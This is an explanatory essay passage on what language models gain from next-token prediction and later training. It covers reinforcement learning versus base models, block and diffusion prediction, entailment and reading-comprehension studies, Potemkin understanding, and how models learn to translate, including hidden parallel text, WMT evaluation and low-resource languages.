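Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Distillation, which trains a model on the reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

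With many attempts, a model also has more chances to guess the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and finds an advantage for reinforcement learning at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems the models solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition set, they could judge only about half a dozen problems for each model, too few to settle the question.

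*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training on simpler problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the whole problem 59 per cent of the time. Softmax gives every possible text some probability, so the base model could always have produced the solution, but a success rate of one in 100,000 is hardly an ability for anyone who wants the problem solved. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually contain a solution.

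Under the simple training scheme above, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every attempt is then exactly average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this keeps standard methods within the base model's range, since the problems that most require new reasoning provide no signal. It proposes a curriculum, ordering the problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones.

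It is also becoming harder to say what a base model contributes. Microsoft AI (2026) reports training its model MAI-Thinking-1 on extra science, mathematics and code between pretraining and reinforcement learning, to prepare it for learning to reason. If a base model has had this extra training, its success at competition problems doesn't show what ordinary text alone can teach.

OpenAI's perplexity figures make post-training look more important than Pachocki's remark suggests. They show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining has improved markedly again since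 GPT-5.3. The figures may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer during those years and measured perplexity on only a small amount of text.

Models trained first to predict text and then with reward can now produce new mathematics. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes reasoning training as "unlocking" pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the system's agents found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another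 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their sessions with OpenAI's coding tool. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not say whether it had been trained on the sessions. Even if the model had seen part of the method, finishing such a proof takes far more than continuing a familiar text. But we can't tell from the proof alone how much of the ability came from each stage of training.

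### Predicting in blocks or out of order

Some newer models don't learn strictly one token at a time, which helps to show how much depends on that form. Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict a block of B tokens from the text before it:

L = −∑ log p(x_l … x_{l+B−1} | x_1 … x_{l−1})

where the sum runs over the blocks and l is the position where each one starts. By the chain rule, the probability of a block is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in principle nothing has changed. In practice, separate parts of the network predict the tokens in parallel, and none of them knows what the others have chosen. If a text could equally well continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", sampling the two words independently gives "New Angeles" a quarter of the time.

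The usual solution is to check each proposed block of tokens by next-token prediction. In the system described in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a verifier judges the proposed tokens in order, each given those before it, and keeps the longest acceptable run. On mathematics problems, the method generated text 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as ordinary decoding. It raised the average score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on six tasks from 60.4 to 61.7, though scores on one of those tasks varied between runs by more than this 1.3-point gain. The researchers added the method to models already trained on next-token prediction, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a model would learn from predicting blocks alone.

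Diffusion language models don't have to generate text from left to right. In a common version, the network is trained to predict a random share of hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. To write a reply, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, often beginning with the tokens to which it assigns the highest probability. T5 was also trained to fill in gaps and could still be fine-tuned to answer questions and translate, so neither skill depends on learning to predict only the next token. The order can still affect how hard a text is to produce. If asked for a large number followed by its prime factors, a diffusion model could in principle fill in the factors first and then multiply them, as a person would.

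## How much reading comprehension does next-word prediction produce?

A chat model's score on a reading test reflects both what it learned from predicting text and what post-training added. To see what prediction contributes, researchers can look for signs of comprehension in the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary sentences, without asking it questions.

One such sign is entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y must be true whenever x is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" but not "One is orange". Philosophers of language and engineers have long used entailment as a test of meaning, because anyone who can tell whether one sentence follows from the other in every pair of sentences must know a great deal about what the sentences mean.

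### Traces of entailment in text

Entailment could affect which sentences appear together. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which the first sentence already implies. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation because it is consistent with the first sentence and adds information. A model that learns which sentences tend to follow which could pick up the difference, even though nobody labels these pairs in the training text.

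Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, looked for this effect in real models, using a score from earlier theoretical work. The theory assumes writers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which tell speakers to give as much relevant information as they can without saying too much. Such a writer is more likely to add a sentence the more it tells the reader, and less likely to add it the more it costs in length and complexity. The score for two sentences x and y is

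log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

where xy is a text in which y follows x, yy is y written twice, and $ marks the end of a text.

The first two terms compare a writer's options after x, continuing with y or stopping. For a Gricean writer, this comparison depends on the information that y adds to x, minus the effort of writing y. The last two terms subtract the same comparison for a writer who has just written y and could write it again. Repeating y adds no information, so this second comparison contains only the effort. Subtracting it cancels the effort and leaves the information that y adds to x, which is zero if x entails y.

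In the table, x is "I have two cats" and the probabilities are invented.

| | y = "I have a cat" | y = "One is orange" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of y after x | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| Probability that the text ends after x | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of y after y | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Probability that the text ends after y | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score (natural logarithm) | 0 | 4.6 |

For "I have a cat", both comparisons give a ratio of 0.0002, so the score is zero. For "One is orange", the first ratio is 100 times the second.

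Merrill and colleagues computed the score with six families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, on four large collections of sentence pairs written by crowd workers. They also used smaller sets that each tested one construction, such as the passive or the words "all" and "some". On the large collections, the score separated entailing pairs from the others much better than chance, though not perfectly. Models that predicted web text better also separated the pairs better. Copies of a 12-billion-weight model saved throughout its training showed that performance on three of the large collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

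However, entailing pairs scored higher than other pairs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This means that real text often continues with a sentence that the reader could already have inferred. Low scores were a better sign of entailment only for some constructions, mainly numbers and the words "and" and "or".

To find out why, the team took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. If a typical alternative to a redundant sentence would convey 10 nats of information (a conservative estimate that uses Shannon's lower bound for the entropy of English), a Gricean writer should produce a redundant sentence at most about once in 22,000. The actual rate was about one in 400 on Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news stories. In 44 per cent of these cases the writer was repeating something, like the reviewer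 who complained of a lemon in their beer and then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. For example, someone telling Anna's story might end with "So she broke her promise", although that already follows from the rest.

Repetition for the sake of inattentive readers doesn't seem to explain the reversal. The team derived a version of the score that should cancel out the effect of repetition, and that version was reversed too. They think explanations are a better candidate. If x makes y easier to take in, writing y takes less effort, and an entailed conclusion may become more likely even though it adds no information. This account doesn't explain why numbers and "and" behave differently. Shared words may also contribute, because an entailed sentence often reuses words from the one before, and models are good at copying. The score beat a baseline that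 used only sentence length, but that doesn't rule out an effect of shared words.

The models' probabilities therefore carry information about entailment, and those of better predictors carry more. But the models learned how people write when one thing follows from another. A researcher who trusted the theory would have read the score backwards.

### Answering from the passage or from memory

A model that is given a passage about Darwin and asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* can answer correctly without using the passage. One way to detect this is to ask the question without the passage. If the model already gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.95, the passage can't have contributed much. Another way is to write passages about things the model can't already know.

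Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, tested seven models and 400 people on very short passages with arbitrary names. One passage reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Nothing in the training text can answer that, so a model that ignores the passage can only guess. The team repeated each question to see whether the answers changed. GPT-4 was right 83 per cent of the time, and Llama 2 and Falcon 66 per cent. The other four models did no better than chance. People were right about 90 per cent of the time and rarely changed their answers, while even the most consistent model gave the same answer three times in a row for only 83 per cent of the questions. The team concluded that the models lacked a human-like understanding of language.

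Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, repeated the test with 120 new participants. Those who could look back at the statement while answering were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-4 and 73 per cent for participants who saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. Goldberg and colleagues consider the second condition more natural, which may be true of conversation. But GPT-4 is more fairly compared with the people who could look back, whom it trailed slightly, because attention gives a transformer access to the whole statement while it answers.

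Their other results are more convincing. OpenAI's later o1 model answered every question correctly. When the team compared the probabilities Llama 2 gave to the right and wrong answers, instead of asking it for a reply, the right answer was more probable every time. Llama 2's poor score was therefore at least partly due to how it was tested. The comparison also shows that the model's probabilities depended on who had done what in the passage. It doesn't show what the model learned from prediction alone, because the version they used had also been through post-training.

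General knowledge can also conflict with the passage. One passage reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing her. But people who kiss someone are often kissed back, and a reader who relies on that will answer yes. Two-fifths of the questions were about actions like kissing, hugging and greeting. People made more mistakes on these, and so did the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini. It is debatable whether "yes" is a mistake, because a friend hearing the story would reasonably infer more than it states, although a lawyer reading a contract should keep to the text.

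### Who did what to whom inside the network

To answer Dentella's questions, a model has to identify which person acted and which was acted on. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* whether word prediction alone teaches this. They used four models without post-training, the largest with 8 billion weights. Three were trained to predict the next token, and the fourth, BERT, was trained to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence follows another.

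The first experiment compared the models' vectors for whole sentences. "The lawyer saved the author" means the same as "The author was saved by the lawyer" and the opposite of "The author saved the lawyer". In all four models, the vectors were more alike for the pair with opposite meanings than for the pair with the same meaning. People who rated such pairs judged the ones with the same meaning to be more similar.

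The information might still have been present in a small part of each vector, so the second experiment trained classifiers to tell, from the vectors of two sentences, whether the same person was acting in both. The sentences used 12 structures, such as "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to", and the classifiers were tested on structures they had not seen in training. Most were right less than 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Classifiers that used attention heads did better. With the best head in BERT, accuracy reached 79 per cent, and the verb usually attended more to the person acting than to the person acted on, whatever the word order. The team could apply this method only to BERT because it needs attention in both directions. Training to predict missing words had evidently taught at least one network to identify who did what, even though this had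 little effect on its overall sentence vectors.

In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (*eLife*, 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki compared such vectors with brain activity. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. Many of the sentences used nearly the same words in different roles. In one, a cameraman brings equipment to a director, and in another the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's vectors were, then calculated the correlation between the two similarities. The table gives the average correlations in the brain's language areas for the 918 pairs that shared many words.

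| Method of representing a sentence | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformer vectors (average of five models) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as who acted | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that the more alike a method rated a pair, the less similar the brain activity tended to be. The transformers did better than a method that ignores word order but worse than the two that mark roles explicitly. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which shared few words, every method had a positive correlation. Studies that use ordinary language could therefore find a good match between models and brains without testing for sensitivity to roles. For example, *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues,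 2026) reports a closer match for larger models.

The *eLife* result is weak evidence about comprehension, though. The five transformers were mostly small or old, and one vector for a sentence leaves out much of what a network computes. When other people rated the similarity of the same sentences, their ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity either, which doesn't show that they misread the sentences. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the human ones, higher than any other method achieved. They also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the method that matched the brain best. Fodor and colleagues state that large language models can clearly interpret sentence structure, but they conclude that the models' vectors don't combine this information with word meanings the way the brain does.

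### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Memory can also make a model look as if it understands a concept. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but it supplied a word that didn't rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked about the word, it acknowledged that it didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named such cases after Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them.

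They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in consistent ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will keep making the same mistake, so a few questions are enough to expose it. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant text as a valid use of the concept or not, and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them agrees with f* everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, passing a human exam doesn't show that they understand it.

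The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met given requirements, failed about as often to edit one, and misjudged whether something was an example about 28 per cent of the time. (The published figure for this last task is 0.55, because the team doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.) Some of the poems used in the tests came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the answers for those poems in advance. Definitions, by contrast, appear in similar words in many textbooks and websites, and a model can reproduce one without being able to use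 it.

A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often they do. This is a serious gap, because the study's argument depends on people not making such errors. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but the examples don't show how often people make them. Rhyme is also especially hard for a network that receives words as tokens, without their sound.

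Another of their tests doesn't need a human comparison. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest rates, about 2 per cent. But these two also had to write new questions, answer them correctly or slightly incorrectly, and then grade the answers. On that task, o3-mini gave a different grade from the expected one 33 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 25 per cent of the time.

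All these models date from early 2025 or before, but *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in more recent work. It compares questions about what a character knows or thinks with questions that require using that information. For Anna's story, the first kind could be whether the neighbour knows that the cat went hungry, and the second whether the neighbour will thank her. On a test called SimpleToM, a Llama model answered 99.4 per cent of the first kind correctly and 27.5 per cent of the second. The gap was under 9 points on another test, and on a third a Qwen model did better on the second kind than the first. Prompting and other interventions closed part of the gap on SimpleToM, so some of the failures occurred in models that were capable of applying the information.

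### What the strongest models can read

Newer language models no longer have many of the reading failures that older ones had. GPT-2 scored far below people on CoQA, a reading comprehension benchmark, but by 2025 even an open model did very well on SQuAD, another such benchmark. Dentella's questions were already too easy for o1.

Until recently, long documents were a clear weakness for language models. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In September 2025, Mai and Attia chose five tests for a public leaderboard at Stanford (*HELM Long Context*), and many of the tests were still difficult for leading models.

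One of the five was OpenAI's MRCR, which separates reading from memory much as Dentella's arbitrary names do. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the same request occurs several times, and it has to retrieve the reply to a particular one. For example, if a user has asked for a poem about cats eight times, the model might have to reproduce the fifth poem. Knowing about cats or poems doesn't help, and finding a poem about cats isn't enough, because seven of the eight are wrong.

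Scores on the version with eight such replies rose very quickly in 2026. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a score of 36.6 per cent on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens (a million tokens is roughly the length of several novels). The best model at around a million tokens was Claude Opus 4.6, with 76 per cent. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3 per cent in the same range as GPT-5.4, and 100 per cent on conversations half as long.

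In "While Anna washed the cat slept on the sofa", most readers at first think Anna washed the cat, and some still believe it at the end. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested models with comprehension questions about such sentences, which linguists call garden-path sentences. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78 per cent. Models had trouble with the same kinds of sentence as people did, and the resemblance was stronger in larger models. This is surprising, because the models had access to the whole sentence when they answered. Some structures are even harder for people. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people's highest average accuracy on any task was 41.7 per cent. Matching people is a poor goal for such sentences, because the right answer depends on the grammar rather than on what most readers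 believe.

GPT-6 Astra's score on MRCR shows that it can keep track of a very long text, which a model needs to do before it can interpret one. But MRCR tasks, such as retrieving the fifth poem about cats, take little interpretation. A model could retrieve the right poem every time and still misjudge whether the poet was being sarcastic.

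## Where does a language model's ability to translate come from?

GPT-2 could translate a little French, although Radford and colleagues had removed non-English web pages from its training text. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, about 500 times less than researchers then used to build translation systems without parallel text. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English and 5 BLEU from English to French.

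BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a human reference. If p_n is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference,

BLEU = 100 × b × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

where b is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, which lowers it. Suppose the reference is "Anna forgot to feed the cat". The translation "Anna forgot to feed a cat" shares five of its six words, three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three longer sequences, so it scores 54. (Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, because a single sentence often shares no four-word sequence with the reference and so scores zero.)

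GPT-2 scored poorly in both directions. Its French was slightly worse than a word-by-word translation made with an automatically built dictionary. Translating into English was easier because GPT-2 only had to recognise French words, and it had been trained on plenty of English. A model that can translate only "chat" and "faim" in "Le chat a faim" has few sensible English sentences to choose from. To write French, it must get the genders, verb endings and word order right.

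Some of the little French that remained in GPT-2's training data came with an English translation. The GPT-2 paper lists passages in which someone writing in English quotes a French sentence and explains what it means. A model has to translate the French to predict such explanations well.

### Translations hidden in the training text

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for such passages in the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, they describe dividing the text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and using software to label the language of each token. About 1.4 per cent of the pieces contained stretches of English and another language. The team read 100 of the English–French pieces. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had related content, such as a summary in the other language. Most of the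 rest mixed the languages for other reasons, such as citing a French book title.

To count the translations, the team used a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, whatever their language. They matched sentences within each piece of text and kept the pairs whose vectors were close enough. This produced over 30 million pairs in 44 languages, with more than a million for each of the most common languages and at least thousands for each of the others. The pairs were also good training data. A small translation system trained only on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

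The hidden translations also showed how to prompt for a translation. Many were preceded by a label, either the language's English name, such as "French:", or its own name for itself, "Français:". When PaLM translated out of English without examples, switching from the English label to the native one raised the share of output in the right language from 69 to 97 per cent. With five examples in the prompt, the label made no difference, so some of PaLM's apparent failures to translate came from not identifying the target language.

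To find out how much the hidden translations contributed, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on text without them. They then removed all other bilingual text, and finally everything not in English. Each time, they replaced what they removed with text from the remaining groups, so the total amount stayed the same. The table gives average scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian. Scores for translation into English are in BLEU, without examples. Scores for translation out of English are in chrF, which compares sequences of characters, with five examples.

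| Training text | Into English, 1 billion weights | Into English, 8 billion | Out of English, 1 billion | Out of English, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 47.7 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 | 18.7 | 44.7 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 40.7 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 25.8 |

Removing the translations, which were only about 0.5 per cent of the training examples, lowered the smaller model's score for translating into English by 59 per cent and the larger model's by less than 8 per cent. The larger model could evidently learn most of what it needed from separate texts in each language.

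The 17.3 in the bottom row is remarkable for a model trained only on English, but the label is a little misleading. The language detector makes mistakes, so some foreign text remained. The model could also translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet, which share many names and words with English. (The published scores into English with five examples are identical for the bottom two rows in every group of languages, which looks like a copying error, so the table uses the scores without examples.)

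### Adding translations on purpose

Filters remove text imperfectly, which leaves some doubt about what the model was trained on. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) instead added known translations to text that was overwhelmingly English. They trained models with 1.1 billion weights on about 167 billion tokens, of which up to 4.5 billion were parallel text in English and either Indonesian or Chinese. Each model was trained on almost the same amount of text, but the text was arranged differently. These are the BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

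| What the team added | Indonesian to English | English to Indonesian | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the Indonesian and Chinese halves | 9.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Both halves, with the pairs broken up | 13.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Intact pairs, at the start of training | 21.0 | 25.4 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| Intact pairs, spread throughout | 33.7 | 31.8 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
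| Intact pairs, at the end | 39.1 | 41.5 | 15.2 | 32.6 |

The most useful comparison is between the third and fifth rows, because those two models trained on the same sentences for the same length of time. In one model's training data, each Indonesian or Chinese sentence came just before or after its translation, while in the other's a random English sentence followed it. Keeping the pairs together more than doubled the Indonesian-to-English score and raised the English-to-Indonesian score nearly tenfold.

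The scores for translation pairs at the start of training overstate how well that method works, because they come from the model's best saved version. Later versions completely lost the ability to translate once the parallel text had run out. Training on billions of tokens of mostly English text had overwritten it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. PaLM's hidden translations, by contrast, were scattered through its training text, so it kept training on them.

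Qorib and colleagues also examined individual words in the model without added translations. For each Chinese or Indonesian word in a test set, they checked whether it ever appeared within 2,048 tokens of its English translation in the training text. Among words of similar frequency, the model was more often correct on those that had appeared near their translations. This fits the idea that it learned from incidental pairs, but these words may also be easier for other reasons. A technical term, for example, is likely to have only one translation. The model was also very bad at translating whole sentences, so the result concerns its knowledge of individual words more than fluent translation.

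### Imitation or shared meaning

One explanation of these results is that models learn to translate by imitating the translations they have seen. Another is that a model learns to represent what sentences mean in much the same way in every language, so it can translate by reading in one language and writing in another. Researchers have found features inside models that are shared across languages, which supports the second explanation but doesn't show how those features arose.

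If models translated only by imitating translations in their training data, removing those translations should make them much worse at translating, whatever their size, and they should translate only in directions they have practised. If they relied only on meaning shared across languages, training on separate texts in each language should be enough, and learning to translate in one direction should largely teach them the other.

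The experiments on model size support the shared-meaning explanation, at least for European languages. Training on translations added little to what a model with 8 billion weights learned from separate French and English texts. Even unpaired texts in the two languages are linked, because names, numbers and many words look the same, and because words for the same thing tend to appear near words with similar meanings. For example, "chat" appears near "souris" for the same reason that "cat" appears near "mouse".

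The experiments on arrangement support the imitation explanation, but they used a small model and two languages further from English. A reversed test gave an even starker result. Models that ended their training on translations from English to Indonesian scored 44.2 BLEU in that direction without examples, but only 0.07 from Indonesian to English, where a model trained with no added translations had scored 1.5. A model that had learned what the Indonesian words meant should have translated them into English better.

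However, the low score doesn't prove that the model lacked a shared representation. It had not forgotten English, since it could still answer English common-sense questions about as well as the model trained in both directions. In its last two billion tokens of training, English always came before Indonesian. It may have learned that format so rigidly that a prompt in the opposite order produced nonsense, whatever it had learned about the words. It also did worse than a model trained without any translations, which suggests that the one-way training did some damage.

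I think the two explanations are best combined, since translations could help to create the shared representation that makes further translations unnecessary.

A model can lower its loss by using one half of a translation pair to predict the other. Suppose the loss on each token of a French translation is 3 nats if the model ignores the English original and 1 nat if it uses it (invented numbers). If one token in 400 belongs to such a translation, using the original lowers the average loss over all the text by 0.005 nats per token. That is about ten times the reduction from the judgement about Anna's narrator in the earlier example, because the original helps with nearly every word of the translation rather than just one. A small amount of parallel text can therefore have a large effect on what a model learns.

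### How well models translate now

The main public test of translation systems is the yearly competition at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Professional raters assessed translations for half of the pairs. Systems had to translate whole documents, which the organisers chose for their difficulty. Most of the systems entered were based on large language models, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025).

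According to a summary of the human ratings by Localazy (2026), a company that sells translation software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best systems for 14 language pairs, and in 10 of those it did as well as or better than the human translation. The human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs. The ratings compared Gemini with just one human translation of each text, and raters may prefer a smoother style, so the results don't show that Gemini translates better than the best professionals. They do show a large improvement over GPT-2, which scored 11.5 BLEU.

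These rankings depend on human ratings because automatic scores can mislead. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that use a quality measure to choose among several translations. Such systems may choose translations that the measure scores too highly.

Human raters often disagree, though. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

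α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A common rule of thumb requires at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. In the 2025 WMT ratings, nearly all language pairs fell below that, and agreement was especially low for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The three researchers acknowledge that the threshold may be too strict for such a subjective task. Random disagreements tend to cancel out over many passages, so a large gap between two systems can still be reliable. Small gaps are more doubtful. The best systems differ mostly in minor errors, and in an older set of ratings, people agreed less about those than about major ones.

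The raters agreed very closely on translations into Egyptian Arabic because about 60 per cent of them were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and the raters gave those zero, as instructed. The four language models that Almaghout and colleagues tested as judges gave the same translations high scores because the meaning was right, despite instructions not to. Whether a translation is correct depends on who will read it as well as on the source sentence.

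The 2026 competition added languages including Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh (WMT, 2026). The title of its findings paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, describes the human evaluation as "contrastive", meaning that it compares translations with one another. This should make small differences easier to judge than scoring each translation separately.

### Languages with little text

Translation is much worse for languages that are rare in the training text. Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* Most of the language models scored lower on English to Tamil, Khmer to English and Arabic to Hebrew. Scores were also lower on average for pairs without English than for pairs with it, as one would expect if models learn partly from translations, since many translations involve English.

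Few developers publish how much of each language a model has seen, so the two researchers used a substitute, the token activation rate:

rate = (different tokens that appear in a sample of the language) / (tokens in the vocabulary)

In one Qwen model, 3,000 passages of Arabic used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in the vocabulary, or 1.63 per cent. A low rate usually means the tokenizer has few whole words for a language and has to build words from small pieces. For 14 of the 15 models, the correlation between this rate and translation quality was between 0.47 and 0.72.

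Despite its name, the rate depends only on the tokenizer and the sample, not on activity inside the network. It can therefore indicate which languages a model will translate poorly, but not what goes wrong when it translates them. It is also only a rough guide to each language's share of the training text. In the model Bloomz, Gujarati made up 0.07 per cent of the text and Tamil 0.50 per cent, yet Gujarati had the higher rate. Qian and Scherrer call their results correlations, and a shortage of training text could cause both the low rate and the bad translations.

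Reasoning models wrote more reasoning when translating into languages with low rates. This helped only some of the models, and longer reasoning can't supply words a model has never learned. For a small Qwen model, the language pairs with the most reasoning also gained the most over the version without reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). For DeepSeek-V3.2 the correlation was −0.98, so the pairs with the most reasoning did worst relative to the version without it.

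For most languages, hardly any text exists to learn from. Nheengatu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has between 6,000 and 10,000 speakers. For *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) collected 14,500 sentence pairs with Portuguese, including a recent translation of the Brazilian constitution, and used them to further train an existing translation model. Doubling the model's size improved translation into Portuguese but not translation of legal text or speech into Nheengatu. GPT-2 showed a similar imbalance. Adding transcribed conversations raised scores on speech by 24 to 27 points on a chrF-like measure but left scores on written text unchanged. Nheengatu also has several spelling systems, and the constitution spells some words in two ways, so a translation can lose points for a spelling that many readers would accept.

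A linguist's grammar book might make up for a shortage of training text. Tanzer and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) with Kalamang, a language of fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua that is almost absent from the web. They gave language models extracts from a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. The best model scores were 44.7 chrF into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. One of the researchers, who learned Kalamang from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0.

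A grammar book contains hundreds of translated example sentences as well as explanations of grammar. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the two and found that almost all of the improvement in the models' translations came from the examples. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as labelling the parts of a word. The models could explain a rule much better than they could apply it in a translation. Carraro and colleagues add that using grammar books in this way works mainly for translating out of the rare language, and for languages with fuller descriptions.

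### When the context decides

An English sentence may not contain enough information to translate it, even into French. In "It feels great to finally see it", the second "it" becomes "la" if it refers to a feminine noun in French and "le" if the noun is masculine. If the previous sentence was about a river, the pronoun depends on whether the translator called it "la rivière" or "le fleuve". Both are good translations of "river", so the English text alone doesn't determine which pronoun is correct.

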